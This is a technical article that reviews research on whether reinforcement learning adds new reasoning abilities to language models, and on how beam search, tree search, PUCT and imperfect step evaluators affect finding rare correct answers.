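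Trained models do not always fall behind the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model's 96.2% on MATH500 at k = 256. The model trained with Reinforce++ also beat the base model by about half a point on both the training and held-out problems. Where a trained model does fall behind, less varied output explains part of the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its pass@k somewhat, but it still trailed the base model.

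Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k on mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that looked guessable, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The models' pass@k curves also crossed in the same way on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

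Deciding whether a model's reasoning is sound takes some judgment. One base-model answer that the paper prints as correct, to a question about residents who own rings and golf clubs, uses the right equation but writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The final answer is right only because the two errors cancel.

Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is per token. They sampled 16 answers from the trained model to each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, these answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own likelier answers. Two problems is very few, and a per-token average can hide a large difference in the probability of whole answers. If each token is 1% less likely, a thousand-token answer is about 23,000 times less likely.

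### Problems gained and problems lost

When average pass@k curves cross, they don't show which problems the model started or stopped solving after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues counted these problems individually and drew more samples, 4,096 or 8,192 per problem for most of the mathematics and up to 16,384 for some puzzles.

Their main subject was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). The ProRL paper argues that long enough training does expand what a model can solve. Four of its eight authors also worked on the *Invisible Leash* paper. ProRL starts from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. It penalizes the model for straying from a reference copy and periodically resets that copy, which is meant to keep the model exploring through a long run.

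Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of this is chance. If both models had a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question with each sample, then with 8,192 samples each, exactly one of them would solve it nearly half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so it doesn't explain a split of 175 to 48. For a 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4, the split was 23 to 16, which could easily be chance.

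Some of the losses may also come from fewer lucky guesses. Most of the mathematics checks covered only the final answer, and ProRL's final answers varied much less than the base model's. A model that gives fewer different answers will reach the right one by chance less often.

The puzzle results show how much the verdict depends on the task and the budget:

| Puzzle type | Base, one sample | ProRL, one sample | Largest budget | Base at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
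|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Coloring a 20-point graph | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (answers are structured lists) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Wu and colleagues count graph coloring as an expansion because ProRL was still ahead at 4,096 samples. But the base model had risen from 41% at 1,024 samples to 90% at 4,096, so a somewhat larger budget might have changed that classification. Boxnet is better evidence for ProRL, because ProRL's lead of about 15 points held over the last few doublings of the budget. On counting legs, ProRL stayed at 30% from two samples to 1,024, so it was almost certain to solve some of the problems and fail the rest.

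ProRL had trained on puzzles from this collection and had learned the expected answer format, while the base model often gave right answers in the wrong format. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and accepted more formats. Part of ProRL's originally reported advantage may have come from formatting.

Coverage can grow when a model trains on data from outside itself. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model along the whole pass@k curve. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of another Qwen model on the same dataset, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, with one sample, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and imitation 36.0%. With 256 samples, imitation scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and reinforcement learning 55.2%.

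### A puzzle family that went from 0% to 100%

The best evidence that a model can learn solutions beyond those it already samples comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* turns Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, into a small programming language that models could not have seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass/fail training with GRPO also failed, because there were no successes to reinforce.

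Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training in two stages. In the first, they ran each program on a set of test tapes and rewarded the model according to the share the program handled correctly. A program that passed six tests out of ten scored better than one that passed three, so the model could learn from failures. After about 100 steps this reward stopped helping, and hardly any programs were fully correct. In the second stage they went back to pass/fail. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

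Nobody ever showed the model a solution. The first stage used a graded evaluator and only had to raise p far enough for pass/fail training to work. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. If one program in a thousand is correct, a step has a better than even chance of producing at least one correct program. Over the long plateau, the model would have written about 346,000 programs.

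The puzzles in the family also share one method, so success on one can make success on the others more likely. Wu and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately. A wrapper with a fixed model and a fixed prompt can't produce this effect.

Easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were suitably related to the target family. Practice on matching patterns in the tape prepared the model for that family, but practice on comparing binary numbers, which was about as difficult, did not. On a harder family, where the program has to add colors to the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose only a little before stalling, even with partial credit, and no program passed all of them.

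Whether the model discovered anything depends partly on what counts as discovery. In a failed attempt that Sun and colleagues print, the untrained model already proposes the right approach, a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. But the model has the machine reject the robot at the first wrong color instead of continuing to look for the sequence. The trained model gets this right. The model could already name this textbook method, and training taught it to carry it out in an unfamiliar language.

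In a separate experiment, they trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine skills it had practiced separately, succeeding 60–70% of the time on combinations where it had previously scored near zero. It still scored near zero on special cases that called for a different kind of solution.

The starting figure of 0% shows that solutions were rare for the untrained model, but it gives only an upper limit on p, the chance that a sampled program solves a puzzle. For a single puzzle, 128 failures put p below 2.3% with 95% confidence. If the count covers all 100 test puzzles, then 12,800 programs failed and the average p was probably below about 0.02%.

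### What catching up proves

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, directly tested whether training had added new solutions. They took the 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

Training fixed problems that the base model could already solve fairly often. "Wrong before training" meant wrong when the model always took its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on the first try, so the result has little bearing on solutions with a p of one in a million.

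Du and colleagues also found that much of an early gain can come from formatting. In a short run on another small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when the grader required special tags around the answer, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when it ignored them. In a comparison where accuracy without the tag requirement started at 30%, a further 2,000 steps of training raised it to 40.8%. They read this as a modest improvement in reasoning. The 64-sample test used a different model, so it doesn't show whether this base model could already sample those later solutions.

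Skeptics mainly argue that if the base model catches up with the trained model at k = 256, training taught the model nothing new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would catch up at a large enough k, so this argument needs a limit on k. Even with a limit, it ignores how many more samples the base model needs. On the dice puzzles, the ProRL model solved every problem with 32 samples per problem, while the base model needed 8,192, or 256 times as many.

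How much this matters depends on whether there is a reliable checker. If there is, the base model in Yue and colleagues' training run solves 69.1% of the held-out problems with 256 samples per problem, slightly more than the trained model solves with the same number. Without a checker, a user has to rely on a single answer, and the trained model is right nearly three times as often as the base model.

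The number of samples needed also compounds over longer tasks. Suppose a base model solves one kind of problem 2% of the time and a trained model solves it 90% of the time. Their pass@256 scores are nearly the same, at 99.4% and almost 100%. But if a task requires solving ten such problems in a single sample, and the successes are independent, the trained model succeeds 35% of the time and the base model about once in 10^17 samples. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ProRL's gains on puzzles like boxnet, where a model may get the individual operations right but rarely combine them into a complete answer.

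The base model's disadvantage comes from having to get all ten parts right at once. If an evaluator could check each part separately, a wrapper could redraw each part until it was right, then start the next. At 2% per part, the base model would need about 500 draws on average to finish.

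## How beam search and tree search reach answers that are rare as a whole

When a wrapper samples whole answers, one bad early step ruins the rest of the answer. Beam search and tree search score partial answers, so they can drop a bad beginning and use their samples to continue better ones. For the same amount of generated text, they can raise the chance of a rare answer millions of times more than best-of-n can, but only if the scores contain information that the proposing model's probabilities lack.

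### Beam search scored by likelihood

Beam search builds several answers in parallel, one step at a time. A step can be a token, a sentence of reasoning or a line of a proof. With a width of K, each round goes as follows:

1. Extend every partial answer kept so far with several possible next steps.
2. Score all the extended answers.
3. Keep the K with the highest scores and discard the rest.

At the end, the search returns the complete answer with the highest score.

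In the standard version for language models, the score is the model's own probability for the text so far, which tends to steer the search away from rare answers. Take a problem that needs ten steps. At each one, the model writes the right continuation with probability 0.1 and one particular wrong continuation with probability 0.9. There are 1,024 possible answers, and the only correct one is the least likely of them all, with p = 10^-10. A beam 1,023 wide would keep every answer except the correct one. Ordinary sampling would at least produce it once in ten billion tries. (A program could simply try all 1,024 answers here, but real models have far too many continuations for that.)

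Likelihood does help if the wrong continuations are scattered. Suppose the remaining 0.9 is split evenly among 90 wrong continuations, so that each has probability 0.01. The right continuation is now the most likely one at every step. The correct answer still appears only once in ten billion samples, but a beam of width 1 finds it immediately, because this kind of search depends on how a text ranks against the alternatives. Sampling at a very low temperature would also find it immediately.

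If the model gives the right steps lower probability than wrong ones, the search has to score partial answers by something other than that probability. *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses a value function, a network trained to predict from a partial answer how well the finished one will score. Its beam search keeps the partial answers with the highest predicted values, however low their probability under the model.

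### Ten steps with a check after each

Finding a correct answer to the ten-step problem by sampling whole answers takes about 10^10 answers on average, or 10^11 steps. With a step evaluator that correctly classifies every partial answer as right or wrong so far, the wrapper can redraw each step until it passes, which takes about 100 step draws in all.

A beam usually draws a fixed number of candidates instead. If the wrapper draws K candidates for each step and keeps one that passes, it completes all ten steps with probability (1 − 0.9^K)^10.

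| Candidates per step | Step samples, at most | Chance of passing one step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.00000001% |
| 5 | 50 | 41% | 0.013% |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 200 | 88% | 27% |
| 44 | 440 | 99% | 91% |

If each candidate step has a one-in-ten chance of being right, a search that samples five candidates per step and must pass ten steps in a row succeeds about 0.013% of the time. That is still 1.3 million times the chance for a single sampled answer. Using the same 50 step samples for five whole answers would raise the chance at most fivefold. The n-fold bound on best-of-n still applies, but to each step separately. Choosing among five samples makes a step at most five times likelier, and over ten steps these factors can multiply to 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

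The number of samples needed also depends on what the wrapper does when all five candidates for a step fail. It needs about 64,000 step samples on average to reach the answer if it starts over each time, but only 100 if it keeps the steps that have already passed and resamples the failed one.

The solution to the 24 puzzle has three operations: 8 ÷ 3, then 3 minus the result, then 8 divided by that. If the imagined model gave each operation a 1% chance, p would be one in a million, and perfect checks would reduce the sampling needed from a million answers to about 300 steps. Feng and colleagues tested their searches on puzzles of this kind with at most 20 candidates per step. With 20 candidates per step and perfect checks, the imagined model would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

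The search in this example relies heavily on the evaluator, which must determine after "8 ÷ 3" that 24 can still be reached. A short program can do this by trying every way of combining the remaining numbers, but in doing so it solves the puzzle without the model.

### When one step holds all the difficulty

Suppose instead that nine of the ten steps always come out right and the remaining step comes out right with probability 10^-10. The success probability p is the same as before. Even with a perfect check, the wrapper still needs about ten billion draws of the hard step. The check only avoids rewriting the other nine steps each time, which reduces the work by at most a factor of ten.

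If the steps have probabilities p₁ to p_H, where H is the number of steps, the average costs in step samples are

with perfect checks: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_H

with whole answers: H / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_H)

When a search checks each step before moving on, the expected number of samples is the sum of the numbers needed for each step, rather than their product, and the rarest steps account for most of the total. A solution with two steps of probability 10^-5 and eight easy ones would take about 200,000 samples. Two problems with the same probability of sampling a whole solution, p = 10^-10, can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred million in the number of samples they need.

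The size of a search step depends on the evaluator. A model might write the key idea of a proof in ten words, each with probability 0.1 given the words before it. If some evaluator can recognize an unfinished version of the idea as promising, the search can build it word by word. Otherwise, the ten words are effectively a single step with probability 10^-10.

### Coverage of whole answers and of single steps

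Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, express the same contrast with two coverage coefficients. Let π be the proposing model's distribution and π* a target distribution, such as the model's answers restricted to the correct ones. Then

C_seq = the largest value of π*(y) / π(y) over all whole answers y

C_step = the largest value of π*(next step | partial answer) / π(next step | partial answer)

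The first is the sequence-level coefficient, C_seq, and the second is the step-level coefficient, C_step. For the original ten-step problem with a single correct answer, C_seq is 10^10 and C_step is 10. With all the difficulty in one step, both are 10^10. C_step is never larger than C_seq, but C_seq can be exponentially larger because the ratios multiply along the answer. If a model picks between two continuations at random at each of H steps and the target always takes the first, C_step is 2 and C_seq is 2^H, which is more than a billion at 30 steps.

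The two coefficients correspond to two ways of sampling from the target. One draws whole answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in the target, which takes time proportional to C_seq. The other accepts or rejects each step. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this takes time of only about C_step × H, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the wrapper knows the exact value of every partial answer.

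On a pass/fail problem, the value of a partial solution is the model's chance of finishing correctly from there. In the ten-step problem, that chance is 10^-7 after three right steps and zero after any wrong one, so a perfect check of each step can be used instead.

Computing the exact value is usually intractable, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out, and small errors in estimating it can compound over a long answer unless the search can backtrack. A popular substitute is to train an evaluator on whether the model's own continuations succeed. When solutions are very rare, that data contains almost no successes to learn from. After three right steps of the ten, one continuation in ten million succeeds, so a thousand continuations would almost certainly all fail, as they would after three wrong steps. The evaluator would need to have learned to recognize progress from other data, such as easier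 problems of the same kind.

### A lower bound on the number of samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on C_seq without scores for partial answers. In their setting, an algorithm has to earn a high reward while keeping its distribution close to that of a base model. It can make two kinds of query: a reward query, which scores a finished answer, and a sampling query, which returns one whole answer to a prompt of the algorithm's choice. They call the second kind an oracle call.

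The weak oracle samples from the base model. The strong oracle also samples from any reweighted version of it that the algorithm asks for:

π_θ(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ / β)

Here φ(y) is a list of d numbers describing the answer, θ is a list of weights that the algorithm chooses, ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the sum of those numbers weighted by θ, and β sets how strongly the penalty ties the target to the base model. The strong oracle stands in for training the model and then sampling from the result. In both versions, the algorithm must sample an answer before it can learn that answer's φ(y) or score it.

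Let Y be the number of possible answers, and let C be an upper limit on the sequence-level coefficient of the best achievable distribution. With rewards scaled to a range of about 1, an algorithm that works on every problem of this kind needs either at least Y/8 reward queries, which amounts to brute force, or a number of sampling queries of at least the order of

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

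In the proof, one high-reward answer is hidden where the base model gives it a low probability. The algorithm must either search blindly for weights θ that make this answer likely, which takes time exponential in d, or draw roughly C answers to find it. The middle term comes from the target itself, because the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps C from exceeding e^(1/β).

This is a worst case, and many real problems have structure that an algorithm could exploit. The bound is close to the best possible, though. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only the weak oracle and a number of samples polynomial in C. Its number of reward queries doesn't grow with C, so finding a rare answer takes more sampling but not more checking.

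They then show that exploring step by step can replace C with the step-level coefficient, under two further assumptions. First, the algorithm must be able to request the next step after any partial answer, instead of only whole answers as before. Second, the target's probabilities at every step must be the base model's multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of known features of the partial answer, then rescaled. The number of sampling queries is then polynomial in the step-level coefficient, the number of features, the number of steps and a few other quantities.

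This result needs no step evaluator, because the rewards still apply only to finished answers. It relies instead on the assumption that a manageable number of features already reflect progress, which lets the algorithm learn from finished answers which partial ones are worth pursuing. A combination lock with ten dials, which opens only when all ten are right, violates this assumption. Fitting every possible combination would take about as many features as there are combinations, ten billion, and the guarantee would then be useless.

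Foster and colleagues consider the assumption fairly minimal for models that write one step at a time. They also show that the assumption can fail even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, and they call the theorem a proof of concept.

### Why branching alone gains little

Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, write that a tree search of width K multiplies the chance of finding a rare path by K^H. A full tree does contain K^H finished answers, but the search has to pay for them. (The formula they give alongside this claim, 1 − (1 − π)^K, is the one for K independent samples, which raises a small chance only K times.)

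For the ten-step problem, a full tree with five candidates after every partial answer has about 9.8 million finished answers and takes 12.2 million step samples to build. The chance that at least one answer is correct is about 0.07%. The same number of step samples would produce 1.2 million independent answers, with a 0.012% chance of success. The tree does about six times better because its answers share early steps, so each takes fewer samples. Sharing steps can never reduce the samples per answer by more than a factor of H, which is ten here.

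If a perfect evaluator prunes the same tree by deleting every wrong step as soon as it appears, the chance of success stays at 0.07%, because the evaluator removes only branches that could not lead to a right answer. This is higher than the beam's 0.013% because this search extends every right candidate, while the beam kept only one. Pruning does, however, reduce the average number of step samples from 12.2 million to about ten, so nearly all the gain from tree search comes from skipping wrong branches.

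Poor pruning can make search do worse than random sampling. On the hardest problems Hong and colleagues tested, search guided by ordinary trained evaluators scored as low as 1.7%, while random sampling scored 2.7%.

### Levin tree search: the model's probabilities as the only guide

A search can also decide where to look using nothing but the proposing model's probabilities. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced Levin tree search, the source of Pendurkar and Sharon's rule of always expanding the partial answer with the lowest

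cost = depth / probability

where depth is the number of steps so far. Always expanding the most probable partial answer would be simpler, but it can fail. If a text can go on repeating itself with certainty, its probability stops falling, and the search may follow it forever while a less likely solution waits elsewhere. That would destroy completeness, the guarantee of eventually finding a solution if there is one. Including the depth makes the endless branch more expensive until the search turns to another.

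Levin tree search finds a solution at depth d with path probability π after at most d/π expansions. It expands partial answers in increasing order of depth divided by probability, so every partial answer it expands before the solution has a depth of at most d/π times its own probability. The probabilities at the tips of the explored branches add up to at most 1, so the depths of those tips add up to at most d/π. The number of expanded nodes can't exceed that sum.

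For the ten-step problem, this bound allows up to 10^11 expansions, the same as the number of steps in whole-answer sampling. The actual number can be lower. If every step has ten equally likely continuations and one is right, the search expands about six billion nodes on average. That is a sixteenth of the work, because the search expands each shared beginning only once and never tries an answer twice, but it is still far more than 100. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound of similar form, so the large number of expansions isn't just due to a weakness in the proof.

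Sampling even has the better guarantee on some problems. The guarantee for Levin tree search depends on the probability of a single solution path, while the one for repeated sampling depends on the total probability of all the paths that work. The small DeepSeek model usually answered MATH500 problems correctly, though each exact text was astronomically unlikely. Sampling solves such a problem in one or two tries, whereas a best-first search over exact token sequences may never finish.

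Pendurkar and Sharon make Levin tree search practical for language models by sampling a few continuations at each point and removing duplicates. Within a tight budget, it matched or beat beam search and depth-first search on three kinds of tasks. Unlike depth-first search, it avoids exhausting a branch that is 51% likely before looking at the 49% alternative.

Their version of the bound covers only answers inside the sampled tree, so it doesn't apply if the right step is never sampled. It limits the number of expansions before the search ends at its first finished answer, which may be wrong.

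Outside hints make the method much faster. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a tree with two branches at every point, a depth of 100 and one solution at the bottom. Finding the solution without hints can take about 10^30 visits. Halfway down, 1,000 points carry a visible mark, and the solution lies beneath one of them. A program that first finds all the marks and then searches below each needs about 2 × 10^18 visits. The hints cut the work by a factor of more than 500 billion, even though 999 of the 1,000 are misleading.

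The algorithm in effect starts a new search at every node and divides its effort according to how promising each starting point looks. In the best case, q useful restart points reduce a search of T visits to about q × T^(1/q). With T = 10^10 and q = 10, that is 100 visits, as in the ten-step example.

### Monte Carlo tree search and the PUCT rule

Once a beam has discarded a partial answer, it can't return to it. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and lets results from deep inside it change where the search goes next. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe an earlier version that repeated four stages thousands of times per move:

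1. **Select.** Start from the current position and keep following the highest-scoring move until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. **Expand.** Add a new position, and store the probability that a neural network, the policy network, gives to each legal move there.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate who is winning by combining a second network's judgment with the result of a quick simulated game.
4. **Back up.** Update the visit count and average value of every move along the path.

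When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. In searches over language, such as those of Feng and colleagues, the moves are sentences or tokens, and the language model supplies their probabilities.

The selection stage uses a formula called PUCT. For a move a, it computes

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy network, N(a) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that grows when other moves get visits and shrinks when the search tries the move itself.

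How soon the search tries a move therefore depends on both P and the values of the alternatives. Suppose there are two moves, c is 1, and the untried move has a probability of one in 10,000. If the familiar move is 0.1 better than the value assumed for the untried one, the search first tries the unlikely move after about a million visits. If the values are equal, it takes about 10,000 visits. If the familiar move is 0.1 worse, it takes only about 100, and an even smaller probability would hardly delay the search. With a good evaluator, the search can thus turn to unlikely moves quickly when the obvious ones are bad, but when an obvious move looks good, it can take much longer than random sampling to try a better but unlikely one.

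After the first visit, the move's own value mainly determines how often the search returns to it. A move with a high value gets more visits, but if it is discovered late, it may not get enough to be chosen. The match version of AlphaGo therefore searched longer when the most-visited move did not have the highest value.

If the evaluator gives the same score everywhere, the values cancel out and the rule always picks the move with the largest P(a)/(1 + N(a)). Visits then become proportional to P, so the search reproduces the proposing model's distribution. This happens on a hard problem when only a complete, correct answer earns a reward and the search hasn't found one yet.

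Tree search can do worse with misleading scores than with none. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analyze a tree in which leaving the main path early earns nearly the full reward, leaving it later earns less and less, and only following it to the end earns the most. The time that AlphaGo's type of search needs to recover from these misleading rewards can grow double-exponentially with the depth, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. They note that the proof would not apply to a program that never revisited finished games.

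### Move 37 and move 78

Two moves from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol show the PUCT rule's strength and its likely weakness. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators and helped it win. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move of his own, move 78. Google reported after the match that each move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and Google DeepMind still gives that figure for both.

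The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how likely a human would be to play move 37. It is probably also close to the probability that AlphaGo's policy network gave the move, because Silver and colleagues trained the network that supplied the search's probabilities to predict the moves of strong human players. They had a stronger network, which had improved by playing against itself, but the search worked better with the human-like one. They guessed that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. If the 1 in 10,000 came from the human-like network, the search's evaluations raised move 37 from a very low probability to first choice.

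Lee played move 78, so AlphaGo needed to anticipate it. The British Go Association's match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, cites a radio interview in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a vanishingly small probability. Under PUCT, a reply with such a low probability gets few visits, so the search explores little of what follows. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position until then, commentators thought it made a mistake at move 79, and Lee won after 180 moves.

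The low probability can't be the whole explanation. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it and could search from the new position, yet it still made mistakes. Its evaluations, or its probabilities for the moves that followed, must also have been poor.

AlphaGo's Move 37 was a single rare step. When candidates come from sampling, checking partial answers saves almost no work in finding such a step. AlphaGo avoided this problem because a Go position has only about 250 legal moves and its search tree included all of them. Move 37 was therefore a candidate from the start, and the search only had to explore it.

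A language model can't list every possible next sentence. If a wrapper samples 20 of them, a sentence with a probability of one in 10,000 is included about 0.2% of the time, and the evaluator can only score sentences that were sampled. Feng and colleagues point to this gap between what a model could write and what the search tree contains. Using single tokens as steps removes the gap, because a program can list the whole vocabulary, but it makes the tree much deeper. The deepest tree they searched was 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

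## How evaluator errors limit what search finds

The ten-step problem took only about 100 step samples because its evaluator never made a mistake. Most real step evaluators are trained models, known as process reward models, that accept some wrong steps and reject some correct ones. Accepting a wrong step wastes work, but extra samples can make up for that as long as a final check catches the bad answers. If the evaluator always rejects a correct step that the solution needs, no number of samples will help.

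### Letting some wrong steps through

In that problem, the model writes the right step with probability 0.1. Suppose the evaluator judges each step on its own, accepting every right step and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the wrapper redraws each step until one passes. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × f)

and a run ends in a correct answer only if this happens ten times in a row.

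| Wrong steps accepted (f) | Accepted step is right | Run ends correct | Step samples per run | Step samples per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 92% | 42% | 92 | 217 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.16% | 53 | 32,000 |
| 30% | 27% | 0.0002% | 27 | 13 million |
| 100% | 10% | 0.00000001% | 10 | 100 billion |

The last column applies only if a reliable check on finished answers lets the wrapper discard failed runs and start again. When f is 10%, the wrapper needs about 613 runs, or 32,000 step samples, which is still three million times fewer than sampling whole answers would take. Without the final check, the wrapper would return a wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

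These errors compound as problems get longer. With f at 1%, a hundred-step problem of the same kind would end correctly in 0.018% of runs, compared with 42% for the ten-step problem. Errors also matter more when the right step is rarer. An evaluator that accepts one wrong step in 10,000 is practically perfect if the right step has a probability of 0.1, but if that probability is one in a million, it accepts about a hundred wrong steps for every right one.

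A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluator is good enough. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search needed an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on re-ranking whole answers, and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists 90% as a requirement. In the ten-step problem, nine candidates in ten are wrong, so an evaluator that rejects everything is 90% accurate but never finds a solution. An evaluator that accepts every right step and 10% of the wrong ones is 91% accurate, yet only 0.16% of its runs end correctly.

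### Rejecting the right step every time

If an evaluator randomly rejected correct steps half the time, the search would need at most twice as much computation, because the wrapper could draw the same step again and have it pass. But a trained evaluator normally gives the same text the same score each time, so if it rejects a step that every solution needs, the search will never succeed.

This could happen in the 24 puzzle, where the solution starts with 8 ÷ 3, which isn't a whole number. An evaluator trained on easier puzzles, where good first steps give whole numbers, might reject 8 ÷ 3 because it looks unusual. The guided search would then never find the solution, while sampling complete answers and checking the arithmetic would still succeed about once in a million tries.

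Some evaluators penalize unusual steps by design. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) uses two kinds of score, a process reward model and "model confidence", which is the average log-probability of the tokens written so far. An improbable step lowers model confidence whether or not the step is correct. Later tokens can raise the average again, but only if the search keeps the step long enough to generate them.

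Tests on finished answers can also reject correct work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker could reject every correct solution, but they say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that come close to this, because a correct repair could pass them only by guessing an unstated function name.

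Sometimes ignoring the evaluator can protect the search from its errors. Suppose the evaluator accepts every wrong step and rejects the right one at one of the ten steps, but is perfect at the other nine. If the wrapper accepts one draw in ten regardless of its score, it reaches a correct answer after about 1.4 million step samples, again assuming a reliable final check. That is far more than the 100 needed with a perfect evaluator, but without this precaution the wrapper would never reach a correct answer.

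### Small errors and late scores

Many step evaluators estimate the value of a partial answer rather than pass or fail it. The wrapper can then sample each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the resulting partial answer. If the values are exact, this method samples exactly from the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of how it fails when the values are slightly wrong.

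In the first, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and every text without a c is correct. The estimated values are exact except when the latest letter is an a, when they are, say, 10% too high. As a result, the wrapper picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many, so the search's distribution barely overlaps with the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the discrepancy between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it reaches its maximum.

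Every text in this example is still correct, so someone who needs just one correct text loses nothing. The error does harm when it suppresses useful answers. For example, a thousand-letter text of only b's becomes about 10^21 times rarer than under the target.

The evaluator's error does more obvious damage in the second example. The model writes zeros and ones at random, the reward is the share of ones, and ones make up 73% of digits on average under the target distribution. The evaluator's values are correct but arrive one step late, so a new digit's score depends only on the digits before it, and zero and one always get the same score. The wrapper therefore picks them equally often, as it would with no evaluator, even though the score one step later reflects whether the choice was good.

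### A search that can take steps back

To use that late information, a search has to be able to undo a step. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, wanders up and down the tree of partial answers. From a partial answer s, it either adds a step a or deletes the last one, at random, with these weights:

add step a: π(a | s) × V(s + a)

delete the last step: V(s)

Here π is the proposing model's probability and V is the estimated value. If the values are exact, the weights for adding a step sum to V(s), so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If the evaluator overrated the last step, the next steps tend to score lower than V(s), and the walk is more likely to go back. In the example with the late scores, the walk goes back 65% of the time after a zero and 41% of the time after a one.

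The main theorem for VGB assumes that the wrapper can score finished answers exactly and that every estimated value is within a constant factor of the true one. Under these assumptions, the distribution of finished answers can be made as close to the target as desired. The number of moves grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The walk often stops at an unfinished answer and has to restart, and counting these restarts raises the growth to roughly the cube. The computation per move depends on the step-level coverage coefficient rather than the sequence-level one, which can be exponentially large.

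A second theorem requires the errors to be small only on average over the target's answers and doesn't require exact final scores. The number of moves then grows with the fifth power of the length. The guarantee is also weaker, ensuring only that VGB gives most of the target's answers at least a reasonable fraction of their proper probability.

Neither theorem covers an evaluator that always rejects the right step by giving it a value of zero. Zero is not within a constant factor of any positive value, and VGB never moves to a partial answer whose estimated value is zero. Backtracking helps when scores are noisy or late, as long as they are positive wherever success is still possible.

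The experiments mostly tested how closely VGB matches a target distribution. On the a, b, c task with trained value estimates, VGB came closer than step-by-step selection, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70, compared with 92 for step-by-step selection. The two methods produced about equally varied test cases.

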